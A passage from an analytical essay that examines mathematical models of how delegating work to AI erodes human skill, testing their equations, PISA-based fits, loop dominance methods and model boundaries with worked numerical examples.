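The person in that model gradually becomes dependent on AI without foreseeing it. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) examines the case where the decision-maker knows exactly how much a given level of AI use will reduce skill.

output = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

dS/dt = κ(1 − u)(S̄ − S) − κuS

Here u is AI usage, from 0 to 1, and S is the worker's skill, measured by what they would produce alone. S̄ is the most skill they could reach. The AI adds α regardless of the user's skill, and β determines how much more it adds for a skilled user. Returns diminish at rate γ because people hand over the easiest tasks first. In the skill equation, κ is the speed of both learning and forgetting. At constant usage, skill settles at S̄(1 − u), so a worker who uses AI for half the job ends up with half the skill they could reach.

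The decision-maker chooses u to maximise the total of all future output, with later output discounted at a yearly rate of δ. The algebra is simplest when β = 1. Output is then S + αu − γu², and the best level of usage is constant:

u = [α − κS̄/(δ + κ)]/(2γ)

The fraction in the bracket is the value of the skill lost through reduced practice. An extra unit of usage lowers the growth of skill by κS̄. Each unit of skill is worth 1/(δ + κ), because its benefits fade at the rate κ and the decision-maker discounts them at the rate δ. Using AI is therefore worthwhile only if α is greater than κS̄/(δ + κ).

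α must exceed a higher threshold for AI to raise output in the long run. Once skill has settled, output is S̄ + u(α − S̄ − γu), which exceeds S̄ only if α > S̄ + γu. Substituting the best usage for u gives α > (2δ + κ)S̄/(δ + κ). If α lies between the two thresholds, a well-informed decision-maker adopts AI and ends up with lower output than before.

If S̄ = 1, γ = 1, κ = 0.3 a year and δ = 0.1, the thresholds are 0.75 and 1.25. An AI with α = 1 falls between them.

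| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Usage | (1 − 0.75)/2 | 0.125 |
| Output at first | 1 + 0.125 − 0.016 | 1.109 |
| Long-run skill | 1 − 0.125 | 0.875 |
| Long-run output | 0.875 + 0.125 − 0.016 | 0.984 |

Output jumps by 11 percent, takes almost seven years to fall back to its starting level of 1, and ends 1.6 percent below it. The decision is still rational because the years of higher output come first, which makes the discounted total 10.16, compared with 10 without AI. Warning this decision-maker about skill loss would not change the decision, since they have already taken it into account.

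### When the loss becomes a trap

Caosun and Aral reserve the term "augmentation trap" for cases where the worker, judged by their own preferences, would have been better off over their whole career without AI. A worker who chooses how much to use AI can't fall into the trap, because they could have chosen not to use it. The trap requires someone else to set the worker's usage, such as a manager who will have moved on before the worker loses the skill.

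In the example, the worker's total gain rises with usage up to 0.125, the best level for the worker, and then falls. The gain is a quadratic function of usage that starts at zero, so it returns to zero at twice that level, 0.25. The trap begins above 0.25, where the gain is negative. The manager sets usage that high if they discount the future by more than 30 percent a year. Caosun and Aral assign a rate of 33 percent to a manager who expects to stay for three years. That manager would set usage at 0.26, just inside the trap.

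A patient employer can cause the trap too, if skill has value to the worker outside the job, such as helping them find another job. Suppose the employer also discounts at 10 percent and sets usage at 0.125. The worker is in the trap if this outside value is more than one-sixth of a unit of output per year for each unit of skill.

Caosun and Aral overstate their case when they say that whenever AI lowers long-run output, a sufficiently short-sighted manager will push the worker into the trap. They argue that the worker's permanent loss grows as the manager becomes more impatient, but usage has a ceiling, so the loss does too. If the worker discounts at 30 percent and α is 1.2, the worker's own best usage is 0.35 and the trap starts at 0.7. Even a manager who cares only about today would stop at 0.6. Long-run output falls in this case, but the worker is still better off.

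When β = 1, usage doesn't depend on skill, so the worked example contains skill loss but no feedback loop. Other values of β create a loop. If β is below 1, the tool replaces skill and the least skilled workers use it most, so the loop is reinforcing. If β is above 1, the tool is most useful to experts. A worker who loses skill then uses it less and starts to recover, so the loop is balancing. A causal loop diagram with one fixed sign on the arrow from skill to delegation can't represent both kinds of tool.

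When β is far enough below 1, workers split into two groups, much as in Huang and Vishnoi's model. In Caosun and Aral's example, potential skill is 5. Workers who start below 1.67 lose all their skill, and those who start above it reach 5. This threshold is hard to reconcile with the 10 percent discount rate they list, because the equations give 1.67 for a manager who places no weight on future skill. A manager who gave future skill some weight would use less AI, and fewer workers would start below the threshold.

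### Adding peer pressure

Park and colleagues, who simulated the effect of AI failures, also describe the loop with two equations:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD(1 − D)D̄

H is human capability, D is delegation and K is the AI's capability, all between 0 and 1. α and β are the rates of learning and forgetting. ε is a small constant, set to 0.01, that lets someone with no skill begin to relearn. γ is the sensitivity of delegation to the gap between the AI's capability and the person's. δ is the strength of peer pressure, which depends on D̄, the average delegation in the population.

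When K is below 1, the system again has one end state with full capability and one with none, separated by a saddle point. At K = 1, the saddle merges with the full-capability state, which stops being stable. Peer pressure makes the safe region small well before K reaches 1. With Park and colleagues' baseline values (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, γ = δ = 0.5) and K = 0.9, the saddle point is at about 0.96 capability and 0.06 delegation. Near that point, people who are better than the AI still delegate more because others do.

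Park and colleagues also argue that the loss is practically irreversible. They estimate that people with no capability would need about 2,000 time steps to get halfway back, even with no AI at all. Solving their equation gives about 92 steps. The larger figure holds only if learning stays at its initial slow rate, but the factor H + ε speeds learning up as skill returns. Full delegation takes about 130 steps to reduce capability from 0.5 to 0.01, so in this model people can regain skill faster than they lose it. They stay dependent because, to relearn, they would first have to give up an AI that outperforms them.

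### Does the fit to school test scores support the loop?

Of the three groups, only Park and colleagues fit their equations to a long series of real data. They used 102 mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, taken from PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The same three values apply to every country: α = 0.013, β = 0.004, and a scaling factor of 787 that converts capability into PISA points. The fitted curves account for 94.6 percent of the variation in scores.

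Park and colleagues fitted only the capability equation, replacing D with external data on each country's rate of internet adoption. Falling skill can't increase delegation in this calculation, so the fit can't show whether the loop exists. At most, it tests whether scores fall where more people are online, and internet access is a loose proxy for delegating mathematics. Park and colleagues acknowledge that current evidence supports their rates of decay but not the tipping points.

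The 94.6 percent is also less impressive than it looks, because much of the variation comes from lasting differences between countries. The three shared numbers can't explain why Finland was far ahead of Indonesia in 2003, so each country's curve has to start from its own score. A forecast that every country would keep its first score would probably do well too.

The same issue affects the comparison with rival models. Park and colleagues use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises a model for each estimated parameter. Lower values are better. Their model has a BIC of 521 with three parameters, compared with 547 for an exponential decline with 16 parameters and 541 for separate straight lines for each country with 30. If the 15 starting scores counted as parameters, as the exponential model's starting levels do, their model's BIC would rise by about 69 to around 590, the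 highest of the three.

Newer scores allow a stricter test of the fitted equation, which lowers scores by at most 0.4 percent a year, when everyone is online. For a country that scores 480, that is about 6 points in three years. OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports that mathematics scores fell by 9 points on average between 2022 and 2025, by 15 in Finland and by 18 in Sweden. In Turkey scores rose by 8, although most people there were online and the equation implies a small fall.

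AI could explain part of the larger drops. The OECD found that 46 percent of students in its member countries use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn, and a chatbot can do far more of a mathematics problem than a web page can. But if chatbots have changed the rate of decay that much, an estimate based on internet adoption up to 2022 is a poor guide to AI's effects. The average science score didn't change significantly between 2022 and 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of skill in every subject.

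*3G Internet and Human Capital Development* (Jain and Stemper, 2024) provides better evidence that mobile internet lowers scores than a correlation between countries does. It compares areas that got 3G coverage at different times, using the results of more than 2.5 million students in 82 countries. The arrival of 3G lowered scores by 4 to 8 PISA points, or about a quarter of a year of learning. This supports Park and colleagues' view that technology played some part, but the effect is much smaller than the 28-point fall in the average mathematics score between 2003 and 2022.

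It also doesn't show that students lost skills by delegating. Jain and Stemper found that students also had more trouble making friends and felt less at home at school, which suggests that phones affected their lives in other ways. Phones may have distracted them, for example. In the OECD's 2025 survey, 28 percent of students said that devices distracted their classmates in most or all science lessons. Education International's *New PISA report reveals decline in student performance amid chronic teacher shortage* (2026) attributes the decline to a lack of teachers as well as shorter attention spans and excessive use of AI. Park and colleagues list the pandemic, curriculum reform and demographic change as possible causes. They reply that scores were falling before the pandemic and that other causes would have to track internet use across 15 countries. They are right about the pandemic, but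 their second argument is weaker because richer countries got online earlier and differ from poorer ones in many other ways.

Park and colleagues also estimate β from four other studies, including the Turkish school trial and the Polish colonoscopy study. Each estimate converts a single drop into a rate. For example, a 17 percent fall over four sessions gives −ln(1 − 0.17)/4 = 0.047 per session. β can be chosen to match any single drop, so these estimates can't confirm the equation either.

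### Can people learn while using AI?

In the basic forms of all three models, a person learns nothing from a task done with AI, but the models differ in how much skill remains. The table gives the level at which skill settles when delegation is constant, using Huang and Vishnoi's default values and Park and colleagues' baseline values. For Caosun and Aral, it gives skill as a fraction of the worker's potential.

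| Share of tasks given to AI | Huang and Vishnoi | Caosun and Aral | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

The last row matters for policy because Park and colleagues recommend that people do 20 percent of tasks without AI. If people delegated all the rest, they would keep at most a fifth of their skill under all three equations. The simulated population did better under this rule, probably in part because its AI could do only 70 percent of tasks.

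The assumption that people learn nothing from AI-assisted work also conflicts with the results for students whose chatbot had safeguards and for people who asked only for hints. Park and colleagues explain the students' results by counting the use of a tutor that gives hints as less delegation. This keeps the equation consistent with those results but makes D harder to measure, since two students could use a chatbot equally often and have different values of D.

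Huang and Vishnoi test a version in which people study the AI's answers and move towards its level of skill. If b is the strength of this learning, a person who delegates everything ends with a skill of bθₐ/(b + Δ) instead of zero. In the default case with b = 2, this is 0.25, and it rises to 0.45 if the AI's skill is 0.9. There are still two end states, but the bad one is much less bad, and it improves as the AI's skill rises.

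Caosun and Aral acknowledge that their model excludes AI use that builds skill. Their worked example is very sensitive to this exclusion. Suppose a fifth of AI-assisted work taught the worker as much as unaided practice. The weight on lost practice would fall from 0.75 to 0.6, so the best usage would rise from 0.125 to 0.2. Skill would settle at 0.84 and output at 0.84 + 0.2 − 0.04, or exactly 1. The long-run loss would disappear, and any more learning than that would produce a gain. Measuring how much people learn per hour of AI-assisted work, for different ways of using the tool, would therefore improve these models more than a more precise rate of forgetting would.

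### Different remedies for different decision-makers

Huang and Vishnoi consider several ways to move the boundary between the basins. One is to penalize delegation, for example by requiring a little extra effort each time someone uses AI. In the default case, a penalty of 0.11 makes an AI with a skill of 0.5 no more attractive than one with a skill of 0.4. That is enough to send the person who started at a delegation of 0.3 to full skill. An evaluator who caught half of all AI-written work and marked it down would have a slightly stronger effect.

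Another suggestion is to teach people to cut back on delegation faster when the AI does worse than they do. This helps experts who already delegate too much, but not beginners, because someone who starts below the AI's skill and is heading for dependence never sees the AI do worse. Delaying access helps beginners more. With the default settings, a person with a skill of 0.4 who first practised alone until they reached about 0.47 could then safely start with a delegation of 0.3.

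The decision-maker in Caosun and Aral's model already knows about the harm, so remedies have to change their incentives or the work itself. A firm could tie managers' bonuses to how skilled their staff are several years later, which would lower the managers' discount rate. It could also redesign the work to raise β, for instance by having junior lawyers draft their own analysis before they see the AI's version.

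Caosun and Aral also suggest more training, which they represent with a higher κ. If κ tripled to 0.9, the best usage in the example would fall to 0.05 and the long-run loss to 0.25 percent. But κ also governs forgetting, and training wouldn't make people forget three times as fast, so this is only a rough guide to the effect of training.

The choice between these remedies depends on whether people delegate because they don't foresee losing skills or because they accept the loss. The accountants at AccComp hadn't noticed what they were forgetting, which fits Huang and Vishnoi's model. A software team that skips practice to meet a deadline, while worrying about its skills, better fits Caosun and Aral's model.

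Caosun and Aral propose an experiment that could help separate the two. A firm would randomly give some managers short-term bonuses and others bonuses that depend on several years of results. If the managers with short-term bonuses adopted more AI and their staff lost more skill, that would be good evidence that incentives drive delegation. The firm could also tell half the managers in each group how much skill their staff were losing. If that information alone reduced their use of AI, many had probably not expected the loss.

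## Finding when a reinforcing loop takes over

A model of delegation usually contains several feedback loops, and their relative strength changes as the simulation runs. Loop dominance means that one loop, or a group of loops, accounts for most of a variable's behaviour at a given time. A reinforcing loop can have little effect for years before it becomes dominant. Modellers have several ways to calculate when that happens.

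### Two loops in one curve

In logistic adoption, people hand tasks to AI partly because others already do:

dD/dt = gD(1 − D)

Here D is the share of tasks delegated and g sets the speed. The equation contains one reinforcing loop and one balancing loop:

delegation →(+) new delegation →(+) delegation

delegation →(−) tasks still done by people →(+) new delegation →(+) delegation

The acceleration of D shows how strongly each loop acts. Differentiating the equation gives

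d²D/dt² = [g(1 − D) − gD] × dD/dt

The term g(1 − D) comes from the reinforcing loop and −gD from the balancing loop. The two terms cancel when D is one half. The table uses g = 0.4 per year and starts with 5 percent of tasks delegated.

| Year | D | Growth of D per year | Reinforcing loop | Balancing loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.019 | 0.38 | −0.02 |
| 3.9 | 0.20 | 0.064 | 0.32 | −0.08 |
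| 7.4 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 10.8 | 0.80 | 0.064 | 0.08 | −0.32 |
| 14.7 | 0.95 | 0.019 | 0.02 | −0.38 |

The reinforcing loop dominates until year 7.4 and the balancing loop dominates afterwards. Delegation keeps growing after the shift, but more and more slowly.

The exact date of the shift is less meaningful than its precision suggests. D takes a year to go from 0.45 to 0.55, and during that year neither loop has more than 55 percent of the combined strength. A slightly different equation could move the date by months. Sato (2017), in *Dominance Analysis Using Pathway Force Decomposition*, tested several forms of logistic growth and found that shifts in dominance happen when the system is in a fragile state.

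### Switching loops off, tracing paths and calculating eigenvalues

David Ford proposed the most intuitive test, which is to switch a loop off and see whether the curve changes shape. When D = 0.2, a modeller can switch off the reinforcing loop by holding the first D in the equation at that value. The equation becomes dD/dt = 0.08(1 − D), and growth starts to slow at once. Holding 1 − D at 0.8 instead switches off the balancing loop and gives dD/dt = 0.32D. Growth still accelerates, so the acceleration must come from the reinforcing loop. The test needs only a working simulation, but the modeller has to repeat it for every period and for combinations of loops, which is slow in a large model.

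*Using Digest to Implement the Pathway Participation Method* (Mojtahedzadeh, Andersen and Richardson, 2003) describes the pathway participation metric, which divides the bend in one variable's curve among the causal paths that lead to that variable. The modeller picks a stock to explain and calculates how its net flow responds to a tiny change along each path. At D = 0.2, the two strengths are 0.32 and 0.08, so the reinforcing loop's share is 80 percent. A related metric, loop impact, keeps the raw strengths instead of converting them to percentages. In *The Concept of Average Loop Impact as a System-Wide Measure*, Hayward (2022) argues that a loop with two stocks needs a separate loop impact for each, because it can affect them differently.

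Eigenvalue elasticity analysis treats a model's behaviour as a sum of simple patterns that grow, decay or oscillate at rates given by the eigenvalues. The modeller calculates how much each eigenvalue changes when a loop gets slightly stronger. Logistic adoption has one eigenvalue, g(1 − 2D), which is 0.24 at D = 0.2. Strengthening the reinforcing loop by 1 percent raises the eigenvalue by 0.0032, while strengthening the balancing loop by the same percentage lowers it by 0.0008.

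This method needs linear algebra and smooth equations, so it struggles with a rule such as "stop hiring when the budget runs out". Schoenberg and Eberlein (2020), in *Seamlessly Integrating Loops That Matter into Model Development and Analysis*, note that the available software rewrites such equations, which measurably changes the simulation. Gonçalves (2008), in *Behavior Modes, Pathways and Overall Trajectories*, adds that eigenvalues mainly describe long-run effects. A change in a growth rate has no effect at the first instant and a larger effect as time passes. An analyst studying short-run effects also needs the eigenvectors, which give the weight of each pattern in each variable.

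### Loops That Matter

In *Understanding model behavior using loops that matter* (2019; journal version 2020), Schoenberg, Davidsen and Eberlein wanted a method that works on any simulation without changes to its equations. Their method compares each variable's values at consecutive time steps, analyzing individual links first and then the loops they form.

Suppose z depends on x and y. The link score from x to z is

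link score = |Δₓz / Δz| × the sign of the link

where Δz is the actual change in z, and Δₓz is the change that would have happened if only x had changed. The loop score is the product of the link scores around the loop. The relative loop score divides this by the sum of the absolute values of all the loop scores, so the relative scores always add up to 100 percent if one ignores their signs.

When D rises from 0.20 to 0.21 in the logistic example, the share still done by people falls from 0.80 to 0.79, and the rate of new delegation rises by 0.00236, from 0.06400 to 0.06636. The rate would have risen by 0.0032 if only D had changed, and fallen by 0.0008 if only the share done by people had changed.

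| Link | Calculation | Link score |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation → new delegation | 0.0032/0.00236 | 1.36 |
| Tasks still done by people → new delegation | 0.0008/0.00236 | 0.34 |
| Delegation → tasks still done by people | only one cause | −1 |
| New delegation → delegation | only one flow | 1 |

The reinforcing loop scores 1.36 × 1 = 1.36, and the balancing loop scores −1 × 0.34 × 1 = −0.34. Their relative scores are 80 and −20 percent, the same split that the pathway metric gives. Schoenberg and colleagues call a loop or set of loops dominant if it accounts for at least half of the change in all connected stocks over the chosen period.

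The original version scored the link from a flow to a stock inconsistently. Suppose a stock's inflow rises from 5 to 10 and its outflow from 4 to 5. The old formula gave these links scores with magnitudes of 2 and 1. If the modeller combined the flows into a single net flow, a mathematically equivalent change, the magnitudes became 1.25 and 0.25. *Improving Loops that Matter* (Schoenberg, Hayward and Eberlein, 2023) corrected the formula so that both ways of building the model give 1.25 and 0.25.

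According to Schoenberg and Eberlein, few modellers used the earlier methods, mainly because each took a lot of extra work. Loops That Matter is now part of the commercial modelling program Stella, where users turn it on with a checkbox. This will make dominance analysis more common, but it also makes it easy to quote a percentage without knowing what it leaves out.

### Where the methods fail or disagree

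The Loops That Matter method works only while something is changing. Suppose competition pushes delegation up by 6 percentage points a year and regulation pulls it down by 6. Both loops are strong, but every score is zero because delegation doesn't change. Eigenvalue analysis can still be used in this case.

The method also leaves out causes outside the loops. If falling prices drove nearly all the growth in delegation, the loops' percentages would still add up to 100. Schoenberg and colleagues recommend loop impact for models in which outside forces cause most of the change, and many models of AI adoption probably fit this description. The percentages also don't show how fast the model as a whole is changing, for which Schoenberg, Eberlein and Davidsen (2024) propose a separate measure in *Measuring the change in behavior of a system with a single metric*.

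Different methods can identify different loops as driving the same simulation. One test case is a model of yeast cells that multiply until their own alcohol kills them. In one phase, Loops That Matter attributes the behaviour to a single loop, in which alcohol raises the death rate. Ford's test identifies that loop and the one in which alcohol slows reproduction, while eigenvalue analysis identifies the death-rate loop and the loop for ordinary deaths.

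*A Comparison of Loop Dominance Methods* (Hayward and Roach, 2024) applies the methods to a simple epidemic model. When nobody recovers, all the methods place the shift in dominance at the point where the curve stops accelerating. When people can recover, which adds a third loop, the methods disagree about the later phases. Hayward and Roach conclude that none is wrong, because one measures how a single stock's curve bends, another measures change in the whole system, and another measures the sensitivity of the system's growth rates. A claim that a loop dominates is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the method and the variable.

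### The same loop can raise or lower delegation

The delegation equation from Huang and Vishnoi is easier to read in terms of odds. If p is the share of tasks delegated, the odds are p/(1 − p), and their natural logarithm, the log-odds, grows at the rate

κ[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

where θ is the person's skill, θₐ is the AI's skill, and κ is the speed at which people adjust. In logistic adoption, the log-odds grow at the constant rate g. Here the rate depends on skill, which itself depends on delegation. The table uses κ = 3 and an AI skill of 0.5. Its last column shows where delegation would go in one unit of time from a start of 0.30 if skill stayed the same.

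| Human skill | Calculation | Growth of log-odds | Delegation after one time unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 × (0.64 − 0.25) | 1.17 | 0.58 |
| 0.4 | 3 × (0.36 − 0.25) | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 3 × (0.16 − 0.25) | −0.27 | 0.25 |

The reinforcing loop between delegation and skill amplifies the rise in delegation when skill is 0.4 and the fall in delegation when skill is 0.6. So we can't tell whether people are becoming more or less dependent on AI just from finding that this loop dominates.

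The earlier example applied Ford's test to this loop by fixing delegation at 0.3, which kept a person with a starting skill of 0.4 from losing skill. By the pathway calculation, the loop already dominates at the start, when skill is still rising but its growth is slowing. About two-thirds of that slowdown comes from the increase in delegation, and the rest from the effect of skill on its own growth. A manager who looked only at test scores at that point would see an employee improving.

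The choice of method can matter a lot at the saddle point, where skill is 0.5 and delegation is one third. Nothing changes there, so Loops That Matter gives every loop a score of zero. But the larger eigenvalue is 0.36, so a small departure in most directions soon grows by about 43 percent per unit of time. This growth depends on the reinforcing loop, because no departure would grow without the link from skill to delegation.

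### Accelerating delegation

Nobody can observe a loop score in a real organisation, but people might notice its effects. The most obvious is that delegation speeds up, although this also happens in logistic adoption with no change in the strength of its loops. With g = 0.4, delegation goes from 5 percent to 7.3, 10.5 and 14.9 percent in successive years, and each increase is bigger than the last.

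Log-odds are a better guide because they rise in a straight line under plain logistic growth. In this example the odds grow by 49 percent every year. If that rate started to climb, something other than the number of people to copy would have changed.

Lost skill could explain faster growth in delegation, but so could better AI. In Huang and Vishnoi's equation, a person with a skill of 0.4 has a growth rate of 0.33 when the AI's skill is 0.5. The rate rises to 0.60 if the AI's skill improves to 0.6, or if the AI stays the same and the person's skill falls to about 0.33. Delegation figures alone can't separate these two explanations.

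Huang and Vishnoi describe how researchers could find when a reinforcing loop takes over. Researchers would count the tasks people delegate to AI in each period, test the AI on comparable tasks, and randomly assign some tasks for people to do without AI. Random assignment matters because people choose what to delegate, and someone who keeps only the easy tasks will seem more skilled than they are.

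Huang and Vishnoi illustrate the procedure with invented data, in which skill falls from 0.70 to 0.60 over four periods while delegation rises from 20 to 38 percent. The log-odds of delegation rise by 0.23, then 0.31, then 0.36, as expected from a reinforcing loop. But they estimate κ and the rate of forgetting from only three changes, so real data would have to cover many more periods.

### Slower recovery after outages

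If people are losing skill, an organisation should take longer to restore its services each time its AI fails. But recovery also slows when AI has been doing more of the work. Suppose AI handles 30 percent of a hospital's scans before one outage and 60 percent before the next. The radiologists have twice as many extra scans to read during the second outage, so they will probably take longer to catch up even if they are as skilled as ever.

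Slow recovery from an AI outage is at best evidence that skill is low. It doesn't show that low skill leads to more delegation, which is the other half of the loop. How people use the AI once it is working again is better evidence of that link. If the least skilled staff went back to it soonest and then used it more than before the outage, the loop would become more plausible, although they might just be clearing the backlog.

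### Weaker responses to warnings

People might cut back on AI a lot after early warnings about its errors, but hardly at all after later ones. That could mean the reinforcing loop now outweighs the forces countering it. It could also mean that the later warnings were less serious, that the AI had improved, or that the people most open to persuasion had already cut back.

The arithmetic of shares can produce the same pattern. Suppose every warning cuts the odds of delegating a task by a third. If people delegate half their tasks, the odds fall from 1 to 0.67 and delegation drops to 40 percent. If they delegate 90 percent, the odds fall from 9 to 6 and delegation drops to about 86 percent. The drop is 10 percentage points in the first case and about 4 in the second, although people took both warnings equally seriously.

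Better AI could explain all three signs, because it would speed up delegation, leave more work to cover during an outage, and give people good reason to ignore old warnings. Seeing all three together is therefore weaker evidence that a reinforcing loop has taken over than three independent signs would be, so tests of how well people work without AI are more useful than a second or third of these signs.

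### Why data support dominance only indirectly

Even perfect data on delegation would not settle which loop dominates, because different models can produce the same curve. The logistic equation can also be written as

dD/dt = gD − gD²

Now gD is the rate at which people hand tasks to AI, and gD² is the rate at which they take tasks back. D follows the same path as before, but the loops are different. At D = 0.2 the reinforcing loop has 71 percent of the combined strength instead of 80, and at D = 0.8 it has 38 percent instead of 20.

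Schoenberg, Hayward and Eberlein give a similar example with two models of an animal population. Crowding increases deaths in one model and reduces births in the other. The population follows exactly the same curve in both, and the balancing loops take over in the same month, but the loops' shares differ.

Delegation can follow an S-shaped curve without any feedback. Suppose a few tasks are very easy for AI, a few are very hard, and most are in between. Suppose also that AI improves steadily for reasons unrelated to how much people use it, and that people hand over each task once AI can do it. Delegation would then rise slowly, speed up and level off. Someone who fitted the logistic equation to this curve would wrongly conclude that a reinforcing loop dominated until delegation reached one half.

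Data can still rule out models. The two versions of the logistic equation imply different flows. When D is 0.2, people in the first version hand over 6.4 percent of all tasks a year and take none back, while in the second they hand over 8 percent and take back 1.6 percent. Counting the tasks handed over and taken back would show which version is closer to the truth.

Huang and Vishnoi also describe results that would count against their model. One would be finding that early reliance on AI makes no difference to later skill among people who started out equally skilled. Another would be finding that better AI does not lower the level of delegation at which people tip into dependence.

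If several models survive such tests, a modeller can run each with many plausible settings and report how often the reinforcing loop dominates. Schoenberg and colleagues suggest combining loop scores with repeated runs of this kind. A finding that the loop dominates by 2030 in 70 of 100 runs would be easier to defend than a single date, but it would still depend on which models the modeller thought to include.

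## What a model includes, takes as given and leaves out

Loop dominance methods can only compare the loops that a modeller has put in the model, so their results depend on the model boundary. An endogenous variable changes because of other variables in the model, as delegation does when it depends on skill. An exogenous variable affects the model but nothing in the model affects it, so the modeller sets it as a constant or a fixed curve. An excluded variable doesn't appear in the model. A boundary chart lists all three kinds, so readers can see what was left out, which a causal loop diagram can't show.

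For a hospital that buys an AI system to read scans, the chart might list delegation and the doctors' skill as endogenous, the system's price as exogenous, and patients' opinion of AI as excluded. If patients started refusing AI readings, excluding their opinion would look like a mistake.

### Explaining behaviour from within

System dynamics modellers prefer to make the important variables endogenous. Keating quotes Forrester's idea of a closed boundary, which means that the behaviour under study can arise without any influence from outside the boundary. Sterman argues that people are too quick to blame outside events. In 2001 the networking company Cisco wrote off $2.2 billion of inventory and blamed the world economy and weak capital spending. Sterman replies that Cisco's own pricing, production planning and credit terms had helped inflate the demand that then collapsed.

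The preference for explaining variables inside the model can go too far. A small country that buys its AI from abroad has almost no effect on how good AI gets, so a model of that country can reasonably take AI capability as given. This is harder to justify in a model of the whole world. Forrester insisted that a modeller needs a question before drawing a boundary, because only the question determines which variables matter.

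### Testing whether a boundary is adequate

A modeller tests a model's boundary by adding an omitted loop and checking whether the conclusion changes. If it doesn't, the smaller model is good enough for the question being studied.

Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, provide a good example. People in their model work alone or with AI, copy others who do better, and lose skill while they use AI. This creates the familiar reinforcing loop. But work done with AI also tends to look alike, so it loses value as more people use AI:

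AI use →(+) similarity of AI-assisted work →(−) value of AI-assisted work →(+) AI use

This loop is balancing. In the simplest version of the model, the net strength of the two loops is

Γ = b(1 − η) − c

where b is the value of fully skilled unaided work, η is the skill that people keep if they always use AI, and c is the value that AI-assisted work loses when everyone uses AI. Let b be 1 and η be 0. If c is 0.25, then Γ is 0.75, and over a wide range of AI quality the population can end up with everyone using AI or nobody using it, depending on where it starts. If c is 1.2, then Γ is −0.2, and the starting point no longer matters. A model without this loop may be adequate for tax returns, which nobody wants to be original, but not for advertising or fiction.

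Park and colleagues ran a similar test, giving the people in their model two skills to address the objection that people could spend the time AI saves them on learning something else. When AI could take over only one skill and people put all the freed time into the other, their total capability ended slightly higher than before. When AI could take over both, both skills collapsed. Whether leaving out other skills matters therefore depends on how many skills AI can take over, which the model takes as given.

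### A boundary chart for five models

The chart covers the society-level map, the diagram of the accounting firm AccComp, and the three 2026 models of delegation and skill. "Inside" means endogenous, "given" means exogenous, and "out" means excluded.

| Quantity | Society-level map | AccComp diagram | Huang and Vishnoi | Caosun and Aral | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside |
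| Human skill | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| AI or software capability | Given | Given | Given | Given | Given |
| Price of AI | Given | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| Law | Inside (limits on delegation) | Given (tax rules) | Out | Out | Given (required practice) |
| Ownership of AI | Out | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| Entry of new workers | Inside (investment in skills) | Out | Out | Out | Given |
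| Rival firms or states | Inside | Out | Out | Out | Out |

None of the five explains AI capability from within. The society-level map includes the wealth of AI companies but not who owns them.

These models also commonly leave out the entry of new workers. Huang and Vishnoi follow one learner, Caosun and Aral follow one worker, and neither model includes retirement. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* similarly criticises forecasts of AI's effect on productivity for assuming that new senior experts will keep arriving. The AccComp diagram has no recruitment either, although newcomers were part of the firm's problem. Its loops can explain how the skill faded, but they leave out how anyone discovered this and the managers' decision to drop the software.

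### Does AI improve because people use it?

Huang and Vishnoi briefly consider an AI that improves over time:

dθₐ/dt = ρθₐ(1 − θₐ)

where θₐ is the AI's skill and ρ sets the speed. In their default case, a person who starts with a skill of 0.4 and delegates 0.1 of their tasks reaches full skill if the AI stays at 0.5. If ρ is 0.3, the AI reaches about 0.77 by time 4. The person's skill peaks at about 0.61 soon afterwards and then falls towards zero. This AI approaches perfection faster than a person can, so anyone who delegates at all eventually ends up without the skill.

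AI capability is still exogenous here, because the AI improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it. We can make it endogenous by replacing ρ with 3p, where p is the share of tasks delegated, and assuming that everyone resembles this person. If people start by delegating 0.1 of their tasks, the AI initially improves as fast as before, and they still lose the skill. If they start at 0.02, they become better than the AI before it has improved much, stop using it, and reach full skill. Delegating little at first prevents the loss in this version, but only postpones it when the AI improves regardless of use.

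Investment could work the same way, since revenue from AI pays for research on better AI. But using AI could also slow its progress. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) extends Caosun and Aral's model by assuming that AI depends on knowledge people gain through unaided practice, and that using AI displaces this practice.

delegation →(−) new human knowledge →(+) AI capability →(+) delegation

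This loop is balancing, so it would make runaway delegation less likely. Catrinescu's main evidence is the decline of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions and a source of training data for early models. The site received more than 200,000 new questions a month at its peak in 2014 and about 1,400 in July 2026. Catrinescu notes that the decline began before language models. AI also kept getting better at programming during the decline, so the loop seems to have been weak so far, at least in that field.

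### Are people one group, or owners and everyone else?

Suppose an economy earns 100, split equally between workers and company owners. AI raises the total to 130 but cuts wages to 40. A model that treats humans as a single group shows their income rising 30 percent, while a model that separates workers from owners shows workers losing 20 percent of their income and owners gaining 80 percent.

If a model separates owners from workers, most people in it lose influence earlier and lose more of it. The split also weakens the claim that humanity as a whole is losing control, because the owners still direct the AI. The danger then looks more like oligarchy, and remedies such as spreading share ownership become relevant. If competition later forces owners to hand their own decisions to AI, they may lose control too, which would strengthen the original claim again. The model therefore needs separate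 variables for how much owners and workers delegate to AI.

Catrinescu similarly distinguishes a firm from its workers. For one reference team, Catrinescu estimates that workers had financed 93 percent of the cost of building the expertise that AI now replaces, while the firm receives the savings. The estimate concerns who paid, and Catrinescu does not argue that the change is inefficient. A model that treats the firm and its staff as one user of AI would show only the savings.

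### One country or several?

In an earlier example, competition raised the share of decisions delegated by 6 percentage points a year, and regulators at full strength lowered it by 10. If a country's share starts at 30 percent, it falls by 4 points a year and reaches zero in under eight years.

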